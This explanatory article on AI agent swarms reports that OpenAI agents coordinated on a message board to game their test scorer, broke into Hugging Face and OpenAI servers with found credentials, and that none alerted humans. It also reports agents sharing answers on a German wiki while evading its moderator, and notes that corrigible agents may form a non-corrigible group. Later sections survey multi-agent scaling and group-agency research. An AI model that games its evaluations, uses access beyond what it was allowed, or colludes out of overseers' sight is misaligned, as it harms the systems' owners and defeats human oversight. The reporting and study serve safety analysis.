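In the clearest case of restraint, one agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It could have sent the email from an account it had reached through a compromised system, but it worried that this might count as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. It asked the group for "CONSENT or VETO", another agent vetoed the plan, and the first obeyed. In its reasoning, the first agent identified the objector as 38148C, the same agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and a way into the company's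 servers.

No agent alerted a human, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that it was not their task or that they had no way to do it, but they did not look for a way. In Google DeepMind's experiment, by contrast, some agents filed complaints about cheating.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. By early morning, all 11 agents that the researchers' AI system had identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues do not know the cause but think an outside process probably ended the runs. Activity fell sharply, and on July 13 Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

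It is unclear whether the group could work without its coordinators, because many ordinary members disappeared at the same time and the attack had produced little that helped with the scoring. On July 13 another agent became an important coordinator, and the survivors turned back to OpenAI's own server and gained administrator access to it.

The board also outlasted many of the agents that built it. A later group of agents rediscovered it and adopted the practice of signing messages. On July 19, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left on the server. According to OpenAI, agents also broke into one of its research clusters that day. A security alert led staff to investigate and begin shutting down the tests, and on July 20 they connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face.

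### How reliable is this account?

The outside researchers could not read all 1,300 transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze them. These AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. Wijk and colleagues also found that the analysts tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and worry that this made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The researchers could not rule out that the analysts had lied.

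This weakens the stories about teams, owners and sacrifices more than it weakens the basic numbers. The researchers tested their records by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors. They traced 93 to the exact step that produced them and six more to a likely author. That is good evidence that the transcripts cover nearly all the agents that used the main board, but weaker evidence that an AI analyst correctly understood why an agent did something.

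OpenAI also limited the investigation. It chose the period and could remove non-public information. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones the researchers had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI requested the other. The researchers did not examine the message board's origins in training or the later attack on OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the internal research model. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger's objection that groups like METR depend for access on the companies they investigate. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that concern about discouraging future cooperation influenced some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

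### Another group on a forgotten wiki

A different group of agents had gathered on the public internet before the attack on Hugging Face. In September 2026, independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective published collusion.wiki, which documents about 18,000 posts. Most were on DSEwiki, a German programming wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The posts appeared under more than 3,700 names, many of which referred to OpenAI. Nolan reports that after Reuters covered the findings, OpenAI confirmed the incident and called it a case of misalignment.

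These agents had to look up information on the web, usually in five rounds. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and, after a long break, only 65 seconds for the next. Many agents received questions that others had already answered. An agent that found those answers on the wiki could get around the time limit, so the messages agents left there were immediately useful to others.

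The agents began by posting useful links on May 24. On June 16 they started writing to one another in large numbers, and over the next seven days they made about 13,000 edits. They asked for answers and tried to find out which questions would come next. When a moderator began deleting their pages, they made backup copies and told others where to look, as Willison describes. Activity stopped on June 22, a day after people using OpenAI's office network first visited the site, and resumed briefly in early July.

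The wiki shows that agents could organise themselves around a much simpler problem than breaking into a company. But the Nightingale researchers saw only what the agents posted, not their private reasoning, so there is less evidence about why they cooperated. The 3,700 names may not correspond to 3,700 agents. The purpose of the exercise is also uncertain. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes it as probably a test of hacking ability, but the agents shared questions about matters such as smoking rates in the United States.

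The Nightingale researchers believe that these agents were distinct from those that attacked Hugging Face, which would make the wiki a second case of self-organisation. The two cases are not fully independent, because both groups apparently came from OpenAI, in overlapping months, and may have learned the same habits in training. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, but don't give enough detail for a comparison.

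Such agents also used sites other than the wiki. Within hours of the report's release, the German AI researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing some that the report did not include, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). He had given the researchers' data to his own AI agent and told it to look for similar traces.

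## Is a large group of agents more capable than its members?

A large group of agents usually gets more done in a given time than one agent, but much of the gain comes from the first ten or so agents. Small teams have also solved problems that a single agent could not solve even with plenty of time. Nobody has yet shown that thousands of agents can do anything that a smaller group could not do with more time.

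Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks far better, much as people think better than other animals. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation.

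A proof might take one mathematician 100 years. A speed superintelligence might finish it in a week by thinking the same thoughts faster. A collective superintelligence could finish it quickly if thousands of members could work on separate parts. A quality superintelligence might see a shortcut that no number of ordinary mathematicians would think of. Bostrom counts a group as a collective superintelligence only if it outperforms existing companies and research institutes as well as its own members.

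### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest known group of cooperating agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether the equations could break down, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, running an unreleased model, proved in 88 hours that the equations can break down. The work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

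Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison estimated that the 300 billion tokens the company used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

People did much of the organising, so the proof is weak evidence of what a leaderless swarm can do. OpenAI's staff divided the agents into groups and asked some to prove that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution as a starting point. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool,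 to share the best ideas from each group, and switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model partway through.

It is also unclear how much the number of agents mattered. Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher, said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit" to the use of many agents, and gave most of it to the new model, according to Understanding AI. He thought 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not run that experiment because of the cost. Brown specialises in groups of agents, so he had little reason to play down their contribution. The earlier success of a group one-hundredth the size also supports his view. But dividing credit by percentage can mislead, because the proof might have been impossible to find without a powerful model and still have taken more than a week without thousands of agents.

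### How much time do extra agents save?

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates the time saved with a formula that economists use for human teams. If N agents work on a job, they finish it S times as fast as one agent would:

S = N^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well the work splits up. Ten agents are ten times as fast as one if λ is 1, and no faster than one if λ is 0. Economists call it the "stepping on toes" parameter because it falls when workers get in one another's way. Understanding AI reports that Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups running GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for human teams. Ten such agents would be about 3 to 5 times as fast as one (10^0.5 ≈ 3 and 10^0.7 ≈ 5).

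| Agents | Speed compared with one agent | Total work compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 5 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 100 | 10 to 25 times | 4 to 10 times |
| 1,000 | 32 to 126 times | 8 to 32 times |
| 10,000 | 100 to 630 times | 16 to 100 times |

If these figures applied to the Navier–Stokes proof, one agent would have needed between one and six years. A group of 1,000 would have needed 12 to 18 days instead of 88 hours, which fits Brown's guess that it could have done nearly as well. This is a rough calculation because Ord's estimate is for a weaker model and the formula assumes that one agent would eventually finish the proof. The formula also sets no limit on how much adding agents can speed up the work, but many real jobs have one. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, no number of agents can finish the job more than ten times as fast as one agent.

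Other measurements support this. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) describes six agents that planned routes for robots and typically searched about twice as fast as one agent. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.4, a little below Ord's range. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, shows the biggest improvement between one agent and ten. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of groups of 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up given more time, so the extra agents mostly produced the same result sooner.

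### Can a team do what one agent never could?

A team can sometimes solve a problem that a single agent can't solve even with far more time. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, tested agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. Some agents played alone, while others posted their findings in a shared workspace, with no manager or assigned roles.

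Teams of five finished 8.0% of the games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five agents that played separately. It would take about 33 separate agents to match a team of five. In one game, LP85, all 64 attempts by single agents failed, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the time.

To check whether the teams did better only because they made more moves, the researchers gave a single agent as many moves on LP85 as a whole team had, five times its usual allowance. Its success rate was 10% or lower on every level. They then split one agent's normal allowance among five agents, and this team did worse than one agent alone. Each member apparently has to explore enough to find something worth sharing before cooperation helps.

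A task about packing irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle shows how a team can produce something new:

1. One agent suggested putting each piece where it would touch the most squares already filled, but its own program ran too slowly for this to help much.
2. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the first one's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to try every piece in every orientation.
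3. A third agent counted contact with the walls of the box as well, so that pieces also fitted tightly into the corners.

This team of three scored 0.945 after three hours. The best of 60 single agents scored 0.883 in the same time, and others that had up to 72 hours never scored above 0.893.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, also found that adding a second agent helped more than giving one agent extra time. On a task that involved sorting the points of a network into categories, an agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12. Two agents working together for 6 hours, which is also 12 hours of work in total, scored 5.4 points more than one agent working for 6 hours. A possible reason, described by Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*,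 is that a single agent can lose sight of the overall goal during a long task and repeat investigations it has already done. One agent might therefore never have found the Navier–Stokes proof, even in six years.

However, teams don't always do better than agents working alone. Most of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 came from four of the 25 games, and on seven games teams made less progress than separate agents. Park and colleagues also tried command-line tasks in which agents had no reliable way to tell whether they were getting closer to a solution, and two agents that communicated did no better than two that didn't. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026) reports that a team with separate roles and a single agent both succeeded on 73.9% of 134 simulated household tasks, although the team had two to three times as much computing power.

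A better model can also make a team unnecessary. GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily on ARC-AGI-3, as Park and colleagues note, whereas five cooperating copies of the older Claude model failed at more than nine in ten games. On some tasks, though, using more agents can partly make up for using a weaker model, which in Bostrom's terms is replacing quality with quantity. Wang and colleagues compared teams running Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, with five separate GPT-5.6 Sol agents that cost the same in total. The teams did better on four of the eight tasks.

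### Why large groups waste effort

Agents waste effort when several do the same work, as some did in the July attack. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that agents working in parallel must coordinate to avoid this. Agents find it harder to divide up work than to agree. In *AGENTSNET*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) placed agents in networks of 4 to 16, where each could talk only to its neighbours. When all the agents had to choose the same number, those running Claude 3.7 Sonnet always succeeded. When each had to join a different group from its neighbours, much as workers take different jobs, they succeeded only 58% of the time. Results got worse as the networks grew towards 100 agents. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones that have trained alongside other agents probably do better.

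Communication takes time too. In *AgentWorld* (2026), a test of cooperation in a simulated world, GPT-5 Mini used 26% of its actions to chat during the tasks it failed. Even with a shared message board, agents have to choose what to read. In the Navier–Stokes project, each agent sent about 270 messages on average, and an agent would have had to read millions to keep up with all the others.

Putting one agent in charge can make a group perform worse. Wang and colleagues replaced the shared forum in some teams of ten agents with a manager that assigned the work and collected the reports. On a task about tracing pollution in groundwater, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team without a manager scored 76.5. The workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of one another's discoveries only through it. This result counts against Alexander Kugaevskikh's claim that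 a system of agents needs an orchestrator, at least for tasks like this one.

A group also wastes effort when its members share a mistake, such as the one OpenAI's agents made about how their test was scored. Even a good idea can narrow the search if everyone adopts it too soon. In one of the teams that Wang and colleagues studied, six of eight teammates resubmitted another member's best solution within ten minutes. Copying like this helps a small team, but in a large one it can leave too few agents trying other solutions.

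This may be why ten separate teams of ten did better than one team of 100. They scored 8% to 30% higher on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them. Scores even fell when a single team grew from 64 agents to 100, whereas Ord's formula would predict a faster search. The researchers explain the advantage of separate teams with a formula for the best score among N independent attempts:

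expected best = μ + σ × a(N)

Here μ is the average score of one attempt, and σ measures how much the attempts vary. a(N) rises slowly, from 0 for one attempt to 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. On the network-sorting task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a σ of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a σ of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92. One team of 100 makes only one attempt, so its score can't be raised by picking the best of several.

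The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and many did not, but for 9 of 12 tasks it still correctly predicted whether teams of ten or single agents would win. The evidence about very large teams is thinner, because Wang and colleagues ran only one to five teams of each larger size. In teams of 64 or more, the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, so a better forum might have prevented some of the decline. OpenAI's staff also kept their agents in separate groups and shared ideas between them only after a while, although one of those groups was 100 times larger than the biggest team in this study.

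### When extra speed becomes extra capability

When time is limited, a group of agents can finish some tasks that a single agent could not, because the group works faster. Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents about two days after the attack on its servers began. By Ord's formula, 700 agents can do in two days what would take one agent roughly two to six months. A single agent might have had the skill to do everything the group did, but Hugging Face would have stopped it long before it finished.

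Speed can also lead to better models. According to Understanding AI, a swarm doing AI research could help produce a smarter model to replace its members, though it would not make the members themselves smarter. Brown doubts that swarms will make this research 100 times faster any time soon, but he does not rule out a threefold speed-up. By Ord's formula, tripling the speed would take 5 to 9 times as many researchers, and a hundredfold increase would take about 720 to 10,000 times as many. More agents also cannot shorten an experiment that has to run for a week. They can run several at once, but only if they have enough computing power.

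But swarms may be better suited to AI research than to most other work, because agents can often measure whether a change has improved a model. In the Microsoft and Berkeley study, teams did best when they could check their progress. λ for AI research could therefore be higher than 0.7.

### Could many systems add up to a superintelligence?

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, argue in *From AGI to ASI* that superintelligence could arise as a property of many coordinated AI systems. They start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a typical person at most mental tasks. They reserve "superintelligence" for a system that beats large groups of human experts in virtually every field. Their yardstick is an imagined group of tens of thousands of experts who work together on one problem for ten years with the technology of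 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

The argument begins with human institutions, which solve problems that no individual could. AI systems could form similar institutions, with a few advantages. A company could make as many copies of a trained AI specialist as it needed, including its memory. One coordinating system could communicate with every member directly, which would remove layers of management. Each member could work on a different part of a problem too large for any one of them to hold in memory. The members might also organise themselves by buying and selling services in a market, without anyone designing the whole system. Even if individual AI systems never got far beyond human ability, a large enough group of them might.

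Ord's formula gives a rough estimate of how large the group would have to be. Suppose 20,000 human experts can do a job in ten years, and AI agents are as skilled and as fast as they are. Finishing in one year would take 27 to 100 times as many agents as experts, or about 540,000 to 2 million. Running that many could become feasible, since Genewein and colleagues expect effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient software, to grow about tenfold a year, or a hundredfold in two years. If each agent instead thought ten times as fast as a person, 20,000 would be enough.

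The calculation favors the argument, though. It assumes that every agent is an expert, which the definition of AGI doesn't require. It also assumes that λ stays the same for groups of a million, although the single teams that Wang and colleagues tested got worse before they reached 100 agents.

Genewein and colleagues also suggest that capability might grow in proportion to a group's size, or even faster. In Ord's formula that would require a λ of 1 or more, well above his estimate. In the Microsoft and Berkeley results, a team of three matched 13 separate agents and a team of five matched 33, but these comparisons may overstate how fast capability grows with team size. Separate agents tend to fail in the same ways, so adding more of them helps little, and it can take many to match even a slightly better team. The researchers also warn that returns may diminish beyond five agents.

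Specialisation is another weak point, because a swarm often consists of copies of one model with different instructions, while human institutions benefit from members who know different things. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that today's groups gain mostly from working in parallel, and leave open whether identical agents can gain more than that. The packing team is some evidence that they can, because three copies of one model improved one another's ideas in ways that none of the single agents matched.

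The Navier–Stokes proof is probably the closest any group of agents has come to the standard in *From AGI to ASI*, but only in one field, and Brown attributes most of it to a better model. Mathematics also suits swarms unusually well, because a computer can check a finished proof. Agents that recommend an economic policy may have to wait years to learn whether it works. Until then, they can't easily tell a good idea from one that is merely popular in the group, and if they follow the majority, even a million agents could all be wrong.

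## When does a group count as one agent?

A group can be more capable than any of its members without being an agent. The average of many people's guesses at the weight of an ox can be more accurate than almost any single guess, but the crowd isn't trying to achieve anything. To count as an agent, a group must have goals and act on them. Philosophers disagree about how much that requires, and researchers have recently turned some of their ideas into tests for groups of AI agents. By these standards, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are a borderline case. They pursued one aim together for several days but had no dependable way to decide as a group how to pursue it.

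### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the most permissive account in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We can use physics, as when we work out where a thrown stone will land. We can rely on a thing's design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. Or we can ask what it would do if it had beliefs and goals and acted sensibly on them, which Dennett called the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program can't calculate what its circuits will do, but can assume it wants to win and predict that it will capture an undefended queen.

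In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as having beliefs and goals does have them, whether it consists of neurons, circuits or people. A group could therefore have beliefs and goals. People already treat companies this way, for example when they predict that an airline will cut its fares once a rival starts flying the same route. They don't need to know which manager will propose the cut.

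Treating a group as one agent is useful only if it predicts something that a simpler description misses. The 37 vibrating robots don't meet this test, because the links between them already explain why they move in sync. A school of fish that splits around a predator and rejoins behind it is a better candidate.

### Three voters and an inconsistent group

Christian List and Philip Pettit set a stricter standard in *Group Agency* (2011). In their account, a group agent needs beliefs about the world, goals, and a way to choose actions based on both. The members don't have to share those beliefs or goals, but the group's beliefs must be consistent, because a group that believes both that a plan will work and that it won't has no sensible way to act.

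Consistency is harder for a group than for a person, as a puzzle called the discursive dilemma shows. Suppose three agents are deciding whether to break into a server. The break-in is worthwhile only if the password works (p) and the server holds the file they need (q).

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

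Each agent's answers are consistent, and the votes are counted correctly. But by two votes to one each time, the group accepts that the password works, accepts that the server holds the file, and denies that both are true.

Majority voting isn't the only method with this problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that every procedure will sometimes give inconsistent or incomplete answers if it accepts any combination of consistent opinions, gives every member equal weight, and treats every proposition the same way. To be sure of avoiding this, a group has to give up one of these conditions. It could vote only on p and q and work out the rest from those results. The three agents would then break in, although two of them think it pointless. If they voted only on the conclusion, they would stay out but have no shared view of what was wrong with the plan. A group could also let one member decide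 everything.

List and Pettit conclude that polling a group's members on a question does not always reveal what the group believes about it. A group that votes on the premises may adopt, and act on, a conclusion that most of its members reject. They therefore treat a group agent as an agent in its own right, even though it consists only of its members.

This matters for AI safety because developers mostly test models one at a time. A swarm that votes on the premises for an attack could launch it even if most of its members would have voted against the attack itself. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes a similar point about corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown. It cites Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who showed that agents that are each corrigible can form a group that isn't.

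### A causal test for group agency

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turned Dennett's idea into a formal test. Like Dennett, they ask only whether treating the group as a single agent predicts what it does. They add that the predictions must stay correct when someone changes the situation, because a description can fit everything a group has done so far and still fail once something changes. The test works like this:

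1. Build a detailed causal model of the members. It shows what each member does, what follows from it, and how each member would change its way of choosing if circumstances changed.
2. Build a simpler model in which one agent with one goal replaces the group.
3. Write down how to translate between the two, so that each outcome or change in the detailed model has a counterpart in the simple one.
4. Change something in the detailed model, such as what some of the members want, and make the matching change in the simple model.
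5. Compare the results. The two models must give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, both when nothing has changed and after every change that has a counterpart.
6. Check that the single agent in the simple model always does what best serves its goal.

The fifth step is the core of the test. As a formula, it is:

P(τ(V) after change y) = P(V* after change ω(y))

V is what happens in the detailed model, and V* is what happens in the simple one. The function τ (tau) translates outcomes, and ω (omega) translates changes.

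The smallest example in the paper is a common machine learning design with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action the critic rates highest. Suppose the left button gives a reward 30% of the time and the right button 70%. The critic predicts these rates, and the actor presses the right button. If somebody raises the left button's rate to 90%, the critic changes its prediction and the actor switches. The critic's goal is accurate predictions and the actor's is high ratings, so neither part aims at the reward itself. Yet a single agent whose goal was the reward would make the same choice each time, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this is true for every change of this kind.

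So the members of a group agent need not share its goal, and sharing a goal is not enough to make them one agent. In another of the paper's examples, two agents with the same goal each choose between A and B. Both receive 2 points if they both pick B, 1 point if they both pick A, and nothing if they differ. If they both start with A, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there forever. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick B, so the pair fails the test.

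They would pass if each agent chose on the assumption that the other would adapt to its choice. Instances of one model might do this more easily than unrelated agents, because each can expect the others to reason as it does. Jørgensen and colleagues say that agents interacting with copies of themselves may need their own definition of rational behaviour, but leave this case for later work.

### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

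Few real groups will match a one-agent model perfectly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also tried to measure how close a group comes. They simulated five countries with 99 to 412 citizens each, 1,000 in total. Every citizen gains from their own country's pollution up to a point, and loses from the combined pollution of all five. Each country votes on how much to pollute.

The researchers then reduced how much individual citizens gained from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new vote results. They tried to predict these results by treating each country as one agent with one set of preferences. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how a change in the citizens' preferences translates into a change in the country's, and they tested it on 500 new examples. They compared its predictions with a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before the change.

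| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The country picks the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A citizen picked at random decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The members were the same in all three cases, so the difference comes from how they made decisions. A country behaves as if it had steady preferences of its own under the first two rules, but under the third its apparent preferences depend on whose name comes up.

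The 95.0% result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers knew beforehand that a perfect one-agent model existed. Under the first rule, the citizens' preferences add up to a country preference of exactly the same form. The remaining error comes from the neural network. The median vote is more informative because nothing guaranteed that a one-agent model would work there. For the random dictator, the network failed to find a useful translation, but that doesn't prove that none exists. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the work as a proof of concept in an artificial world where each country chooses a single number.

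### Ruling out a group agent

For safety, it would be useful to know in advance that a group can't become an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group doesn't adapt to what benefits it, and so is not an agent in any interesting sense, if three conditions hold. First, no member would ever change its way of choosing, however much the rest of the world changed. Second, the simple model keeps all the information that the group's decision directly depends on. Third, every change in the simple model corresponds to a possible change in the detailed one.

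The Kilobots appear to meet the main condition. Each reacts to its neighbours, but its rule for reacting would be the same whether or not forming a letter K was useful. Language-model agents don't obviously meet the condition, because they change their plans when they learn that something else would work better, so the result can't rule out agency in the July group. Jørgensen and colleagues hope that a fuller theory could support safety methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a judge find the truth. Debate stops working if the two systems collude, and a proof that they can't form a collective agent would rule that out.

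### Is everything an agent, then?

An old objection to tests based on prediction is that almost anything can pass them. Dennett's own example was a lectern. If we said that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, its behaviour would fit that description.

Jørgensen and colleagues concede that, formally, anything that regards every outcome as equally good counts as a rational agent, because whatever it does is the best it could do. They reply that such a description avoids false predictions only by making no informative ones. They therefore define a "non-trivial" agent as one that behaves differently in at least two sets of circumstances even when its immediate inputs are the same. The lectern doesn't qualify because it stays where it is in all circumstances.

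The reply deals with lecterns, but requiring only two sets of circumstances is a weak test, because someone could still watch a group, note how its behaviour changed, and invent a goal to fit. A better safeguard is to decide what the goal looks like first and then predict cases nobody has seen yet, as the researchers did with their 500 new examples. Claims about swarms rarely meet that standard, because people usually decide what a swarm's goal was after it has acted.

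### More than the sum of its parts

A group might act as a tightly connected unit whether or not it has a goal. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looks for that connection in the data alone, without a causal model of the members.

The measure depends on synergy, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. For example, if a lamp is on only when exactly one of two switches is up, the position of one switch gives no information about the lamp unless you also know the position of the other.

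Riedl's ten agents played a game that rewards this kind of dependence. Each agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how many others were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

Suppose ten agents must make guesses that add up to 137, and each keeps halving the range. They all guess 25, for a total of 250, which is too high. Next they all guess 12, for a total of 120, which is too low. They then try 18, 15, 13 and 14 and get stuck, because ten equal whole-number guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. They can succeed only if they don't all guess the same number, for example if seven guess 14 and three guess 13.

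One of Riedl's scores compares the group with its members:

S = I(group now; group next) − the sum of I(each agent now; group next)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. "Group" means how far the total is from the target. A positive S means that the group's present state provides more information about its next state than the members' separate guesses provide in total.

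The score counts shared information more than once, which matters for swarms of copies. If ten agents all carry the same 0.2 bits of information, the formula subtracts 2 bits, although together they supply only 0.2. This overlap can make the score negative even when there is real synergy. Riedl therefore used other measures too, including one of synergy in pairs of agents and one of how well the guesses of three agents together predict the group's next error.

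Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the plain condition, agents received only the game's instructions. In the second, each agent also received an invented personality, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, agents had personalities and were also told to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

After a correction for chance patterns in small samples, the typical S score was above zero in all three conditions, which suggests some structure beyond the individual members. But only about 3.5% of groups passed the test individually, no more than chance would produce, so the finding depends on pooling many groups. Pairs of agents showed significant synergy in 37% of the plain groups, 44% of the groups whose agents had personalities, and 18% of the groups whose agents had personalities and also had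 to think about the other agents.

One measure tracks the shared task by testing whether the guesses of three agents predict the group's next error. They did so reliably only in the third condition. Agents in that condition also differed from one another most consistently, as if they had settled into roles. In the other conditions, any synergy had little to do with hitting the target. Riedl concludes that a prompt can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group, and similar patterns appeared with three of the four other models tested. With the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, the groups' guesses mostly kept swinging between too high and too low.

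Greater integration did not clearly make the groups better at the game, as success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor overlap between members predicted success on its own, but groups with plenty of both did better. The measurements also depend on how the data are analyzed. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two, the third condition showed pair synergy under one statistical correction but not under another.

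A high score wouldn't make a group an agent either. Riedl warns against reading synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition, because it also arises in very simple systems. Riedl's measure can show that members depend on one another, and the causal test complements it by checking whether the group acts as if it wanted something.

### Was the July group one agent?

The July agents do reasonably well on Dennett's test. If we treat everyone on the message board as one agent that wanted to fool the scorer, we would expect it to try several methods at once and shift its efforts to whichever looked most promising. Wijk and colleagues describe three main approaches before the attack: swapping the program that agents had to break into for an easier one, altering the records of agents' actions, and interfering with the scoring itself. When the opening at Hugging Face appeared, hundreds of agents left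 these projects for it within hours. The main organiser seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face after the agents it sent to look for a link to the test found none.

However, a simpler description, with no group agent, also predicts much of this. If a radio station announces that a bridge is closed, 500 drivers may turn off at the same exit without forming a group agent. The July agents were mostly instances of one model, with similar impossible tasks and the same false belief about the scorer. Many of them would have responded to the same news in the same way even if each had been trying only to raise its own score.

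A group counts as one agent only if it does things that its members' separate interests explain badly. The best example is the effort to learn about the scorer from agents that had already finished. After the first attempts on July 9, the work mostly stopped. The main organiser then read the reports, put new agents in charge and had them recruit volunteers. Several attempts failed on July 10. Early on July 11, about a dozen agents began offering files and suggestions to one promising volunteer. After it submitted its task, the beginning of the command that ran the scorer appeared on the board, and later agents used this to design better experiments. The plan outlasted many of the agents that worked on it, and those that ran the experiments could gain nothing from the results, although many thought they had little left to lose.

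The answer is more mixed on List and Pettit's account. The group had a goal and something like beliefs, which it revised in light of evidence. For example, agents first suspected that their computing environments restarted when memory ran out, but that theory lost support when many agents reported restarts with plenty of memory free. The group also had procedures for settling some disputes. OpenAI describes a protocol on the board for resolving conflicting actions, and small teams used owners, vetoes and precedents.

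But these procedures covered only particular files and jobs. The agents had no way to settle what the group as a whole believed or would allow. Some guessed that part of the scorer ran on Hugging Face's servers, while the main organiser thought a connection to its own test was unlikely, and the attack went ahead with the question unresolved. One agent's veto ended the plan to email a dataset's owner, and one agent's "GO" set off the unauthorised code. Both decisions might have gone the other way if different agents had been reading the board at the time.

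That resembles the random dictator in the simulation. The group was steady in what it aimed for, since nearly all of the 100 agents whose motives Wijk and colleagues examined were interested in the scorer. But understanding the scorer was the main motive for only about 60 of them, while about 30 mostly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Which methods the group found acceptable depended on which agents happened to be there.

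Anderson offers two explanations for why the group behaved worse than its members might have alone. Contact with the others may have made each agent more willing to misbehave, or the swarm may itself have been an agent with worse aims than its members. Only the second explanation requires a group agent. The agent that decided to continue because its peers were doing so fits the first explanation. But both can be true, and deference may connect them. According to Anderson, OpenAI thinks training models to work under an orchestrator made the agents more willing to defer to one another. The more readily members replace their own goals with the group's, the better we can predict their behavior by treating the group as one agent.

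The July group was therefore probably an agent in Dennett's sense for a few days, with a single narrow goal. It only partly met List and Pettit's standard, and some of the small teams came closer to it than the 1,200 did together. Nobody has yet published a causal test of the group or applied Riedl's measure to it.

### Data that would decide

The causal test requires researchers to change something and see what happens, so they would need to run a harmless version of the July set-up many times. Some changes would separate the two explanations:

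| Change | What one agent would do | What separate agents would do |
|---|---|---|
| Give some members a task they can solve alone | Keep them on whatever job the group needs | Solve their own tasks and leave |
| Make helping costly for the helper | Accept the cost if the group gains more | Mostly refuse |
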